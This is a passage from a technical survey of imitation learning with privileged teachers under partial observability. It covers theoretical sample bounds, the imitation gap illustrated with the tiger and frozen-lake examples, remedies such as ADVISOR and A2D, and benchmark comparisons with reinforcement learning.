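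The saving in ε comes from copying actions directly. *Adversarial imitation* instead infers a reward from the demonstrations while the student practises in the environment. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the number of demonstrations it needs again grows as 1/ε², but is smaller when the designer considers a narrower range of rewards possible. If the designer considers only one reward possible, the method needs no demonstrations and is ordinary reinforcement learning.

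### When the learner cannot see the state

In all these results the student sees the same state as the teacher. Hiding the state makes reinforcement learning much harder. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, study problems in which the last L steps of observations and actions determine the latent state. For example, a single camera image may show a robot's position, but it takes a few in a row to show its speed as well. Efroni and colleagues prove that a learner that never sees the latent state may need on the order of A^L/ε² samples. They also give algorithms whose sample requirements grow exponentially with L but only polynomially with the horizon.

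A lock with four buttons and a ten-press code shows where A^L comes from. The lock gives no sign of success or failure until the last press. There are 4¹⁰ possible codes, about a million, and the learner can only try them one by one. If it can see the mechanism during training, it knows at once whether each press is right, so it makes at most three wrong presses per position, or 30 in all. After training, it no longer needs to see the mechanism because it has learned the code.

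*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes the *deterministic filter condition*, which means that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state. Every problem of Efroni and colleagues' type satisfies this condition, even if L is large and unknown. Training first produces a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning on the latent states, then uses recorded states to learn a decoding function that updates an estimate of the state after each observation. The student applies the teacher's policy to the decoded state. The number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial in H, A, S, 1/ε and the number of possible observations.

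The theorem shows the benefit of latent states in training, which a reinforcement learner can use too. Cai and colleagues also analyse a method whose value estimates depend on the latent state during training, while its policy sees only the history. One version needs polynomially many episodes on problems where the observations are informative but don't determine the state. Copying the teacher can fail on these problems even with unlimited data. The version's computing time is *quasi-polynomial*, slightly worse than polynomial. Cai and colleagues also review earlier theorems that need no special condition on the problem. These show that polynomially many episodes are enough if the learner sees the latent states at the end of each episode, although the planning is intractable in general.

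The deterministic filter condition may also be too strict for robots that rely on cameras. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the latent state in three simulated walking and running tasks. The networks kept making errors, especially early in an episode. Song and colleagues caution that imperfect training could also account for some of these errors.

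### Computing time

A learner can have enough episodes and still take too long to compute a good policy from them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study problems in which every observation determines the latent state, but the learner does not know which state each observation corresponds to. Polynomially many episodes are enough for these problems, so the only question is computing time. They compare the time needed for *regression*, which is predicting a label from an observation, with the time needed for exploration, which here means finding a set of policies that between them reach every reachable state. For any polynomial factor, they construct a family of problems on which exploration takes longer than regression by at least that factor.

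The proof assumes that a problem called *learning parity with noise* is hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string with a label for whether it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and many of the labels are wrong. Specifically, the proof assumes that the time needed to find the set grows faster than any polynomial as the fraction of wrong labels approaches one half.

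In a simplified version of the construction, the latent state is a single bit. Each observation contains one such report, flipped if the bit is 1, and an encrypted copy of the bit. In regression, every observation comes with a label that usually matches the bit, so the learner can use the label to undo the flip. A learner that explores has no labels and can only combine two observations from the same episode, which cancels the bit but compounds the noise. Suppose that each report is right 51% of the time and each label matches the bit 75% of the time. The regression learner then gets examples that are right 50.5% of the time, while the exploring learner's examples are right only 50.02% of the time, which makes the puzzle much harder.

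A clairvoyant teacher's actions depend on the latent state and could serve as labels of this kind, although Golowich and colleagues do not discuss teachers. They note that the gap closes if the learner already has a policy that explores well. A teacher that heads straight for the goal does not provide such a policy.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) asked which kind of supervised learning would make exploration feasible in these problems. They showed that, under a mild condition, regression on pairs of observations is both necessary and sufficient. If the learner can also return to earlier states, as many simulators allow, something close to ordinary regression is enough, which makes exploration easier even without a teacher.

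### A few questions to an expert

A learner can also combine reward with imitation. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL*, Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that sees rewards, can return to the state it has just left, and may ask an expert which action the expert would take. The expert's value in any state is a weighted sum of d known features, but the learner does not know the weights. Even with this structure, a learner without an expert may need exponentially many samples in d or H.

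The DELPHI algorithm starts from the most optimistic weights that fit the expert's answers so far. In each state it looks for an action whose reward, added to the predicted value of the next state, equals the predicted value of the current one. If it finds such an action at every step of its test episodes, its policy earns roughly the predicted value. If no action fits, the expert's action does not fit either, so the weights must be wrong, and DELPHI asks the expert. Each answer gives a linear equation that does not follow from the earlier ones. There can be at most d + 1 such equations, which limits the number of questions.

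Once the algorithm has to estimate these quantities from samples, it needs on the order of d ln(B/ε) questions, where B bounds the size of the weights. This number does not depend on the horizon. For d = 20, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 46 before constants. However, the algorithm may also need up to the order of d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ steps of exploration, which is about 10¹⁷ if H = 100 and A = 4. Amortila and colleagues count questions and exploration separately because human answers may be costly. They also prove that any learner with a polynomial amount of exploration needs at least about √d questions in the worst case. They point out that a single question is enough in most earlier examples of exponential difficulty, much as one demonstration is enough on the tree.

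### The cost of obtaining the teacher

These comparisons mostly leave out the samples needed to obtain the teacher. Sun and colleagues assume that the program can look up the optimal cost-to-go or estimate it without bias, and the teachers in their robot simulations had themselves been trained by reinforcement learning.

A human teacher needs no training in the simulator, but every answer takes up a person's time. Sun and colleagues' theorems do not apply directly to human teachers, who can rarely give a cost-to-go for each action. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) add that it is unclear how to estimate the cost-to-go if the learner observes no rewards. Their own algorithm, OVI, asks only for actions, but its guarantee requires many answers, with the number growing as H⁵/ε⁴. When the teacher is human, it makes sense to compare methods by the number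 of answers they need. DELPHI's guarantee requires far fewer than OVI's, provided that a reward and a simulator are available.

A planner needs computing time and a model of the environment. On the ten-level tree, it can work backwards from the leaves, comparing two branches at each of 511 junctions. This single pass produces every label the student could need. It also finds the best path, so a student that can see the whole state has nothing left to learn. The planner must first know the average cost of every leaf. If the designer wrote these costs into the simulator, producing the labels takes almost no extra work. Otherwise, someone has to measure the costs by sampling the same 512 leaves as the reinforcement learner.

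A teacher trained by reinforcement learning saves no samples in the worst case if it sees only what the student sees. Training the teacher and then the student is itself a form of reinforcement learning, so the √(SN) lower bound applies to the two stages together. This argument fails if the teacher sees latent states, because the A^L bound covers only learners that never see them.

How many episodes such a teacher saves depends on how much memory the task requires. Suppose that S = 50, A = 4, H = 20 and the total reward is at most 1. One of Zhang and colleagues' bounds implies that training the teacher on latent states takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, or 80,000/ε². Training the student takes further episodes. Without latent states, a learner may need 4^L/ε² episodes, which is about a billion/ε² for L = 15 but only 256/ε² for L = 4. This exceeds the figure for training the teacher once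 L reaches 9. Well-known programs for Atari games act on the last four frames, and for a memory that short the A^L bound gives no reason to expect a saving.

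## What a student can learn from a teacher that sees more

The sample counts so far measure how quickly a student approaches its teacher. A student that sees less than its teacher may never match it, even with unlimited data, so the policy it would converge to also matters.

### Advice averaged over the belief

For value imitation there is an exact answer. Suppose the mapping robot has the history ψ and tries the action a, and the planner labels this pair with Q(s, a), the total reward that follows. Many maps fit the same history, so in the course of training the same pair comes with many different labels. The student cannot tell these cases apart, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label:

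$$\tilde Q(\psi,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s\mid\psi)}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

This is the teacher's value for the action, averaged over the student's belief. Choudhury and colleagues prove that imitating the clairvoyant teacher is therefore equivalent to imitating a "hallucinating oracle", an imaginary planner that has only the student's history. The oracle works out the belief, uses it to average the clairvoyant teacher's value for each action across the possible states, and takes the action with the best average. The student learns these averages from its training data without computing a belief. Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues (2017) had already proved a version of this equivalence for the mapping task in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*.

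The rule itself dates from 1995, when Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed it as a shortcut for planning under uncertainty. It is known as *QMDP* or *hindsight optimisation*. Each value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the teacher, which observes s, takes over straight after the action. Averaging these values amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Under that assumption, no action is worth taking for the information it would reveal, because the state will be revealed anyway.

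Choudhury and colleagues repeat the older warning that QMDP policies do not act to gain information. This hardly affects their mapping robot, which is rewarded for seeing new surfaces and so gathers information anyway. They also give a guarantee for a variant without travel costs, in which the expected gain from a measurement shrinks as the robot takes more. In that variant, the student earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible policy's reward, minus an allowance for training error.

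### Two doors and a tiger

In the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning under uncertainty, information brings no reward by itself. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Suppose the student can also wait for a reward of 0, and the episode ends once it opens a door. The clairvoyant teacher knows where the tiger is, so it opens the safe door at once and receives 10.

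Under action imitation, half of the teacher's labels at the start are "open left" and half are "open right". None is "listen". The student learns to open a door at random, which earns on average

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot(-100)=-45 .$$

On-policy training does not help, because the student's episodes end before it has heard anything.

Under value imitation, the student compares three averages:

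- opening either door: ½ · 10 + ½ · (−100) = −45
- listening: −1 + 10 = 9
- waiting: 0 + 10 = 10

The 10 in the last two lines is what the teacher would earn by opening the safe door at the next step, so the student waits. At the next step it has learned nothing and faces the same three numbers, so it waits again. It earns 0, although its labels gave waiting a value of 10 every time. Good evidence would not change this, because opening a door that the student believes is safe with probability p is worth 110p − 100, which is less than 10 unless p is exactly 1. If the episode has a fixed last step, waiting is worth 0 there and opening a door is still worth −45, so the student waits to the end.

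A policy that listens does better. It counts the reports for each side and opens a door when one side leads by k. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67, so with k = 3 the odds that the door is safe are 5.67³ ≈ 182 to 1, a probability of 99.45%. The expected reward for opening it is 110 × 0.9945 − 100 ≈ 9.40. Each report moves the lead towards the correct side by an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the average lead for that side when the policy stops is 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) ≈ 2.97. The policy therefore needs an average of 2.97/0.7 ≈ 4.24 reports. Each one reduces the reward by 1, which leaves about 5.2.

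| Lead before opening | Chance the door is safe | Expected reward for opening | Average number of reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 96.98% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.45% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.90% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

More labels cannot close the gap between 0 and 5.2, because the teacher does not need to listen and its labels reflect only the loss of 1 from listening.

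### The imitation gap

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) coined the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's best copy of it. They prove a counterpart of the averaging result for actions. With enough data, the student's probability of taking an action is the teacher's probability averaged over all the states that look the same to the student. The same gap arises when a language model without the worked solution imitates a teacher that has it.

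In the Poisoned Doors example with four doors, the first door opens only with a long code, which is the same in every episode, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change between episodes. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student can't see which door that is, so it learns to pick one of the three at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3, when it could have entered the code and received 1. Reinforcement learning after the imitation may not fix this, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is worse than starting from scratch.

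Averaging can also waste time without directly reducing reward. Weihs and colleagues describe a student that starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The student can see only a short way, but its teacher knows which end has the goal. Until the student sees an end, half its labels are "left" and half are "right", so it learns to step left or right at random. If the ends are 20 steps away and the student sees one step ahead, this random walk takes 19² = 361 steps on average to see an end and about 20 more to reach the goal. A student that picked a direction and kept to it would take 39 steps on average.

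The gap can also make a student unsafe. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) trained a student to cross a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the far side and −100 for hitting the weak ice. The teacher knows where the weak patch is and walks past it. The student sees only an image in which the patch does not show. It copied the teacher and learned to walk straight across, for an average reward of −26.6, whereas going round the lake earns 4. The teacher's route was safe only for someone who knew where the weak ice was. The researchers also trained policies on the images by reinforcement learning, but these had not learned a good route either when the training budget ran out.

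They prove that an optimal teacher leads to an optimal student if the student's averaged policy can reproduce the teacher's actions exactly. If a small difference remains, there is no limit to how much reward the student may lose. They think exact reproduction is unlikely in practice.

### A student that copies itself

In many tasks, a student soon discovers the information it needs but lacked at the start. For example, a walking robot can detect slippery ground after a few steps. The student could then act like its teacher if it used its history correctly, but students trained by behaviour cloning often fail to do so.

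Bagnell gives the example of a car that has to decide repeatedly whether to change lanes. The student sees the distance to the exit, the traffic, any broken-down vehicle on the shoulder, and the previous decision. Human drivers nearly always continue with what they were doing, so the rule "repeat the previous decision" is 99% accurate on their recordings. On the road, the previous decision is the student's own, so once it has decided to change lanes, it never breaks off, even when another car is in the way. Driving researchers have reported this *latching effect* for two decades. An early group expected that a robot trained on successive camera frames would turn in circles, because the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle so well.

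Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, traced the effect to a mistake in updating the belief. Their example is a bandit, a row of levers or *arms* of which one, c, is correct throughout an episode. After each pull the student sees a plus or a minus, which is wrong with some small probability. The teacher knows the correct arm and nearly always pulls it. Starting from equal probabilities, the two kinds of student arrive at these beliefs after actions a_i and signals o_i:

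$$p_{\text{cloned}}(c)\propto\prod_i \pi^{*}(a_i\mid c)\,P(o_i\mid a_i,c),\qquad p_{\text{on-policy}}(c)\propto\prod_i P(o_i\mid a_i,c).$$

The extra factor π*(a_i | c) is the probability that the teacher would have pulled that arm. Including it is right for the demonstrations, because the teacher's pulls are excellent evidence about which arm is correct. It is wrong when the student acts on its own, because the student's choice of arm gives it no new information about which one is correct.

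In an example with three arms, the teacher pulls a wrong arm 1% of the time and the signal is wrong 5% of the time. The student starts without knowing which arm is right, pulls arm 1, which is wrong, and sees a minus. For the cloned student, the weight of arm 1 is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, and the weight of each other arm is 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475, so it gives arm 1 an 84% probability of being right. After a second pull of arm 1 and a second minus, this rises to 98%. The on-policy student leaves out the teacher's factors, 0.99 and 0.005, and gives arm 1 a probability of 2.6% after the first minus, so it tries another arm.

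A worse teacher can correct the cloned student's failure. If the teacher pulls a wrong arm 20% of the time, the weights after one minus are 0.04 for arm 1 and 0.095 for each of the others, so the cloned student moves on to another arm. Swamy and colleagues ran such students on a five-armed bandit for 2,000 pulls. Small changes in either error rate could drop the cloned student from matching the teacher to chance, which is one correct episode in five. The on-policy student matched the teacher wherever the signals carried any information. These students computed their beliefs with the formulas above, so the experiment shows what perfect training would produce.

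Swamy and colleagues also prove a theorem for tasks where a long enough history reveals what the teacher knows. For an on-policy student, the average shortfall per step in a very long episode is at most the recoverability constant u times the error that remains once the history is long, because early mistakes drop out of the average. For a cloned student, the bound adds up the errors of the whole episode, including early ones that no student could avoid, and on some problems the shortfall is that large. In two simulated running tasks, the teacher knew the target speed and the student had to work it out. Including the last five steps in the student's input lowered the cloned student's reward on average, but did not sharply lower the DAgger student's.

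On-policy training is not always enough, though. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* that DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning on their search tasks. They explain that DAgger labels one step at a time, so its student averages over the possible hiding places at every step and dithers, much like the student in the corridor. Dithering is probably less harmful in the running tasks of Swamy and colleagues, because every step brings new evidence about the speed.

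Poddar and colleagues' method, ASTEROID, lets the student search first and then has the teacher perform the whole task with the same hidden state. The student trains to predict the teacher's actions from the record of its own search. Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors. In the first round, the student has seen only the teacher's demonstrations and picks a door at random. In the next round, each record contains one attempt. If the student failed at door A, the teacher goes to B half the time and to C half the time, so the student learns to try one of those two. After one more round, it has learned to try the third door after failing at the other two. It now needs (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 attempts on average, while a student that ignores its history needs 3. With ten doors, the figures are 5.5 and 10.

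This is a form of *posterior sampling*, in which a policy draws one possibility from its belief and acts on it until the evidence rules it out. The student learns to search this way even though its teacher never searches. Poddar and colleagues prove that ASTEROID's extra loss over K attempts, compared with true posterior sampling, grows in proportion to K, and that it can grow as K² if the student learns from a fixed set of records. Across eleven environments, ASTEROID earned about twice as much reward as the methods they compared it with for the same amount of searching. It also needed up to about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning.

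It can do so because opening a wrong door in this example does little harm and tells the student something. In the tiger problem, opening the wrong door even once is disastrous, and the teacher never listens, which is the safe way to find out where the tiger is. An ASTEROID student would open a door at random there and earn −45. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reduce the student's uncertainty if getting the information requires actions the teacher never takes, and that the student's searching may be unsafe.

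### When longer memory helps

Between a tiger that the student must choose to listen for and a state that it can simply read off lie tasks where the observations usually show the state but sometimes mislead. Song and colleagues analyse these with two quantities. The *decodability error* at step h measures how unsure a student with its full history still is:

$$\varepsilon_h^{\text{decode}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\max_s b_h(s)\,\big],$$

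where b_h is its belief. If the likeliest state has probability 0.9, the error is 0.1. Consider a student that draws a state from its belief and does what the teacher would do there. Song and colleagues prove that, with the total reward of an episode between 0 and 1, this student falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over the episode.

The *belief contraction error* measures what a student loses by having a short memory. It is the average distance between the belief about the state based on the whole history and the belief based on only the last L observations and the actions between them. If the error is small, a reinforcement learner that sees only this recent history has nearly all the information about the state that the whole history provides. The student may still be very unsure of the state, but a longer memory would not make it much surer.

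To compare the two, Song and colleagues use a model in which an observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and can be anything otherwise. With S states and L observations, the belief contraction error is at most 2√S(8δ)^{L/2}. If δ = 0.01, every two extra observations shrink this bound to 8% of its previous size. The bound is the same whether the state changes predictably or at random.

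For decodability it makes a great deal of difference. If the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the state and the action fix the next state exactly, then a student that has located the state can keep track of it by calculation, and each new observation adds to the old evidence. Uncertainty shrinks exponentially as the episode goes on. Song and colleagues show that an on-policy student with a memory of L then falls short of its teacher by at most

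$$O(\delta)+2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

For S = 100, H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 12.8 with a memory of four observations, which makes the bound vacuous because the total reward is at most 1. The term falls to 0.08 with a memory of eight and 0.007 with ten. That leaves the term of order δ, which comes from the first few steps, when the student has not yet seen enough. The guarantee for reinforcement learning is similar but lacks this term, so under deterministic dynamics a student loses little by imitating.

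If the state changes completely at random at every step, old observations carry no information about the current state. The student can rely only on its current reading, which misleads it with probability δ, so it misses the teacher's action at that rate throughout the episode, however long its memory. Song and colleagues prove that there are problems where the student's episodes differ from the teacher's by at least a constant times δH for every L.

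Reinforcement learning copes well with this extreme case because it does not train the student to match the teacher. Suppose that a car's sensor reads "clear" and is right 99% of the time. The teacher knows whether the road is clear and drives at full speed when it is, so a student that copies the teacher's most likely action drives at full speed whenever the sensor reads "clear". A reward maximiser learns to slow down if the penalty for a collision is large enough. A student that imitated the teacher's values would also slow down, since the next state does not depend on the action here and the averaged values rank the actions correctly. The negative result therefore applies to copying actions. In Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as random noise in the motors increased, which fits the theory.

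The analysis also suggests a simple remedy. Confusing two states does no harm if the teacher acts the same way in both, so the bound can use the error in predicting the teacher's *action* instead of the decodability error. A teacher trained with extra motor noise tends to take similar actions in similar states. In noisy environments, students of such a teacher did better than students of a teacher trained with exactly the noise the students faced.

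### Repairs that bring reward back

A smoother teacher still does not listen for tigers. Most other repairs let the student's reward influence training.

ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, mixes the two kinds of learning state by state. Its loss is

$$w(s)\cdot\text{imitation loss}+(1-w(s))\cdot\text{reward loss},\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)},$$

where α is a constant. To obtain d(s), ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone, with the student's observations, and measures how far it is from the teacher in state s. If the teacher is deterministic and the auxiliary policy gives its action the probability p, the weight works out as p^α. In the tiger problem with α = 4, this is 1/16 at the start, so reward decides almost everything and the student is free to discover listening. Once one side leads by three, the weight is 0.98 and the student can copy the teacher's choice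 of door.

Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks. On Poisoned Doors it earned the maximum score of 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for reinforcement learning. In one version of a lava-crossing game, the teacher ignores a light switch that the student needs, so the switch plays much the same role as listening for the tiger. ADVISOR scored 0.8 there, while every other kind of method scored 0, including those that combined imitation and reward with fixed weights or in sequence. In a realistic house simulator, ADVISOR reached a given point in 88% of episodes, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a named object, ADVISOR succeeded about twice as often as reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training (23% against 11%), but reinforcement learning was slightly ahead by the end (32% against 30%).

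ADVISOR's weight on imitation depends on how predictable the teacher is, not on how much reward a mistake would lose. If one door is safe with probability 0.9, ADVISOR with α = 4 still gives imitation a weight of 0.66, although opening that door gives an average reward of −1. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in teacher-guided reinforcement learning (TGRL) by training a second policy on reward alone and comparing how much reward the two policies earn. The weight on imitation rises when the guided policy earns more and falls when it earns less. They reported better results than earlier combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning, without having to tune the balance by hand.

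Another group of fixes changes the teacher. Warrington and colleagues' *adaptive asymmetric DAgger* (A2D) alternates between training the student to imitate the teacher on-policy and using reinforcement learning to adjust the teacher so that its student would earn more reward. On the frozen lake, the teacher learns to walk round the lake even though it can see the weak ice. In a second task, Tiger Door, the student can press a button to find out where the hazard is, but reaching the button requires a detour. An ordinary teacher never pressed the button, so its student had to guess and earned −54. A2D's teacher learned to press the button even though it did not need to, and its student earned the optimal 2. On both tasks, A2D found the best policy for the student in about as many interactions as reinforcement learning takes with access to the full state.

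Messikommer, Xing and colleagues use a gentler version in *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024). The teacher maximises the task's reward minus a penalty for actions the student fails to predict. In the tiger problem, a large enough penalty would make it worthwhile for the teacher to listen first, since the student can then predict which door it will open. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues demonstrated the method on drones that fly by camera and on robot arms. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), Li, Xie and Lu train a privileged "guider" by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to what the learner can do. The learner mostly imitates the guider. They prove that this method can reach the same optimum as direct reinforcement learning, and it beat earlier methods on noisy control tasks and memory tests.

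These repairs have more requirements than plain imitation. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that ADVISOR must wait until its auxiliary policy has learned something, and that A2D needs a teacher it can modify and train from scratch. A2D therefore cannot use a human driver or a fixed planner as its teacher.

They also give up a good part of the original claim. A clairvoyant teacher can show what to do once the facts are known, but not which facts are worth gathering. Where that matters, the student or its teacher has to learn it from reward, through the trial and error that imitation was supposed to avoid. One of them must try listening several times in a row and then open the right door before the reward can reinforce that sequence. A designer who chose imitation because the reward was hard to write, or easy to exploit, faces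 that problem again.

A student can also benefit from hidden information without a teacher. In *actor-critic* methods, a policy learns from a second network, the critic, which estimates how good the policy's actions were. The critic is not needed after training, so it can receive the latent state while the policy receives only its observations. Cai and colleagues analysed a method of this kind. The critic estimates how well the student will do if it continues to act, so its estimates, unlike a clairvoyant teacher's values, do not assume that the student's uncertainty will vanish. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the idea to robots that must look around before they act. It trains the policy to repeat whichever of its recorded actions such a critic rates as better than average.

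*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared an early version of the privileged-critic method with DAgger, using a teacher that saw the full state and performed the tasks perfectly. The DAgger student learned much faster at first, then levelled off below the policy trained with the privileged critic in every environment. The comparison didn't count the teacher's own training, so the student's early lead was smaller than it looked.

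## Head-to-head experiments in simulators and on recorded workloads

A fair comparison of imitation and reward maximisation has to count the teacher's training as well as the student's. Song and colleagues made such a comparison to test their theory about noise and memory.

### Walking robots with and without motor noise

Song and colleagues used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that had to run, and a dog and a humanoid that had to walk. The policies saw only camera images, normally the last three frames, while the teacher saw the exact state of the body. The teacher was trained with MR.Q, a recent reinforcement learning algorithm, as was the reward maximiser that learned from images. They repeated each experiment five times and plotted reward against wall-clock time, with the teacher's training time spread over the student's curve.

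Without motor noise, DAgger reached the highest final reward on all three tasks, and did so sooner than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. Time here means computing time, so the result doesn't show how many episodes using a teacher saved.

The students did well even though the images left out much of the information the teacher acted on. When Song and colleagues trained a network to predict the state of the body from the images, its squared error was 0.006 for the left elbow's angle but 0.82 for the left ankle's rotation speed. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 on their scale, so the network's predictions of ankle speed were only slightly better than that.

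When Song and colleagues added random noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its lead generally grew with the noise. They also varied the policies' memory between two, three and four frames. A longer memory sometimes improved the reinforcement learning policy but slowed its training, and it did not help the DAgger student. Both results fit their theory. Their estimates of how much a short memory loses on each task fit less well, because the loss was largest for the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible reward.

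A designer can recover some of the lost performance by training the teacher with more noise than the student will face. Song and colleagues trained five teachers with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and had students imitate each one in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. The gain from a noisier teacher was large on the humanoid and small on the dog.

This could happen if a range of foot placements keeps the humanoid upright. A teacher with steady motors can use any of them, and may choose opposite ends of the range for two postures that look the same on camera. With shaky motors, placements near the ends are risky, so the teacher always aims for the middle, which the student can predict. If the noise is too strong, no placement is safe and the benefit may disappear. It also disappeared when the student's own environment had no noise, and the best student there was the one whose teacher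 had trained without noise.

In their last experiment, Song and colleagues tested how errors compound by varying the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. They rescaled the rewards so that every episode had the same maximum, and divided each student's shortfall by its average error in predicting the teacher's action. This ratio grew strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks, but their students could see everything their teachers saw. Song and colleagues conclude that errors probably compound more because the student cannot represent the teacher than because it has too few demonstrations. If so, anyone with a clairvoyant teacher can take little reassurance from the theorem about behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss.

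In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on the simulator's state, then used DAgger to train a student on images. They compared the student with policies that learned from images by reward alone. On hard tasks the student had a clear advantage and its results varied less, but it did not outperform those policies on every task. Imitation often shortened the training time, but its advantage in the number of samples was less pronounced. Song and colleagues cite the study for the stronger claim that imitation converges faster and more steadily than reinforcement learning from images.

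Training can be faster in this way without using fewer episodes because an episode with images takes more computing time than one without. The simulator has to draw every frame and a large network has to process it, whereas the teacher trains on a short list of numbers. A teacher may therefore need a great many episodes and still train quickly. The time saved is useful to an engineer with a simulator and a deadline, but it is different from the saving in episodes described in the theorems.

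### The experiments of 2017 and their weak opponents

Much larger gaps appear in the older literature. Sun and colleagues tested AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks. In one experiment, the policy had to swing up an *acrobot*, a pendulum with two links and a motor at the joint, within 200 steps. A random policy almost never gets it high enough to earn any reward. Sun and colleagues reported that two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and truncated natural policy gradient, failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials. AggreVaTeD's student ended up 5.8% better than its teacher. On the easier task of balancing a pole on a cart, it beat its teacher by 25%.

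Yet Sun and colleagues had trained the acrobot's teacher with a deep Q-network, the reinforcement learning algorithm known from Atari games, so reward maximisation could evidently solve the task. The two algorithms that failed, including REINFORCE from 1992, learn from each batch of episodes once and then discard it. A deep Q-network stores its experience and reuses it many times, which helps when success is rare. The comparison also doesn't count the episodes used to train the deep Q-network.

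In another test, the teacher was truly clairvoyant because it received the full state, while the student received only the link positions. The student reached 92% of the teacher's score, and the reinforcement learners made no progress.

The second well-known result from that paper concerns handwritten algebra. The policy reads images of the symbols in an equation and decides step by step which symbol depends on which. The teacher has the correct answer. The score is the share of symbols whose dependency the policy identifies correctly. Every method was limited to the same 400 sets of equations.

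| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | about 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.256 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.813 |
| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.826 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 |

All the trained policies in the table are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. The policy trained on-policy with costs-to-go scored 0.92. A fair comparison is the policy that first copied the correct answers and then trained on reward, which scored only 0.10 lower. The paper gives a margin of about 0.1 on each of these two scores. Reinforcement learning from a random network scored 0.26, but hardly anyone who had the answers would start that way. Behaviour cloning alone reached 0.813, so most of the advantage over reward from scratch came from having the answers, and on-policy training with costs-to-go added the rest.

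Path search was the other early test problem. In *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation*, Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Scherer trained a search policy called SAIL on 200 maps of each kind and tested it on 100 others. They compared it with two reward maximisers: cross-entropy search, which tries random variations of a policy and keeps the best, and Q-learning, which learns to predict the search effort that follows each action. All three had 15 rounds of training. The figures below measure search effort, and 1 is the worst possible.

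| Type of map | SAIL | Behaviour cloning | Cross-entropy search | Q-learning | Straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating gaps | 0.039 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single trap | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.057 | 1.000 | 0.184 |
| Shifting gaps | 0.104 | 0.464 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| Forest | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.121 | 0.041 |
| Trap and forest | 0.147 | 0.384 | 0.182 | 1.000 | 0.410 |
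| Gaps and forest | 0.221 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maze | 0.103 | 0.238 | 0.479 | 0.399 | 0.185 |
| Several traps | 0.479 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.648 |

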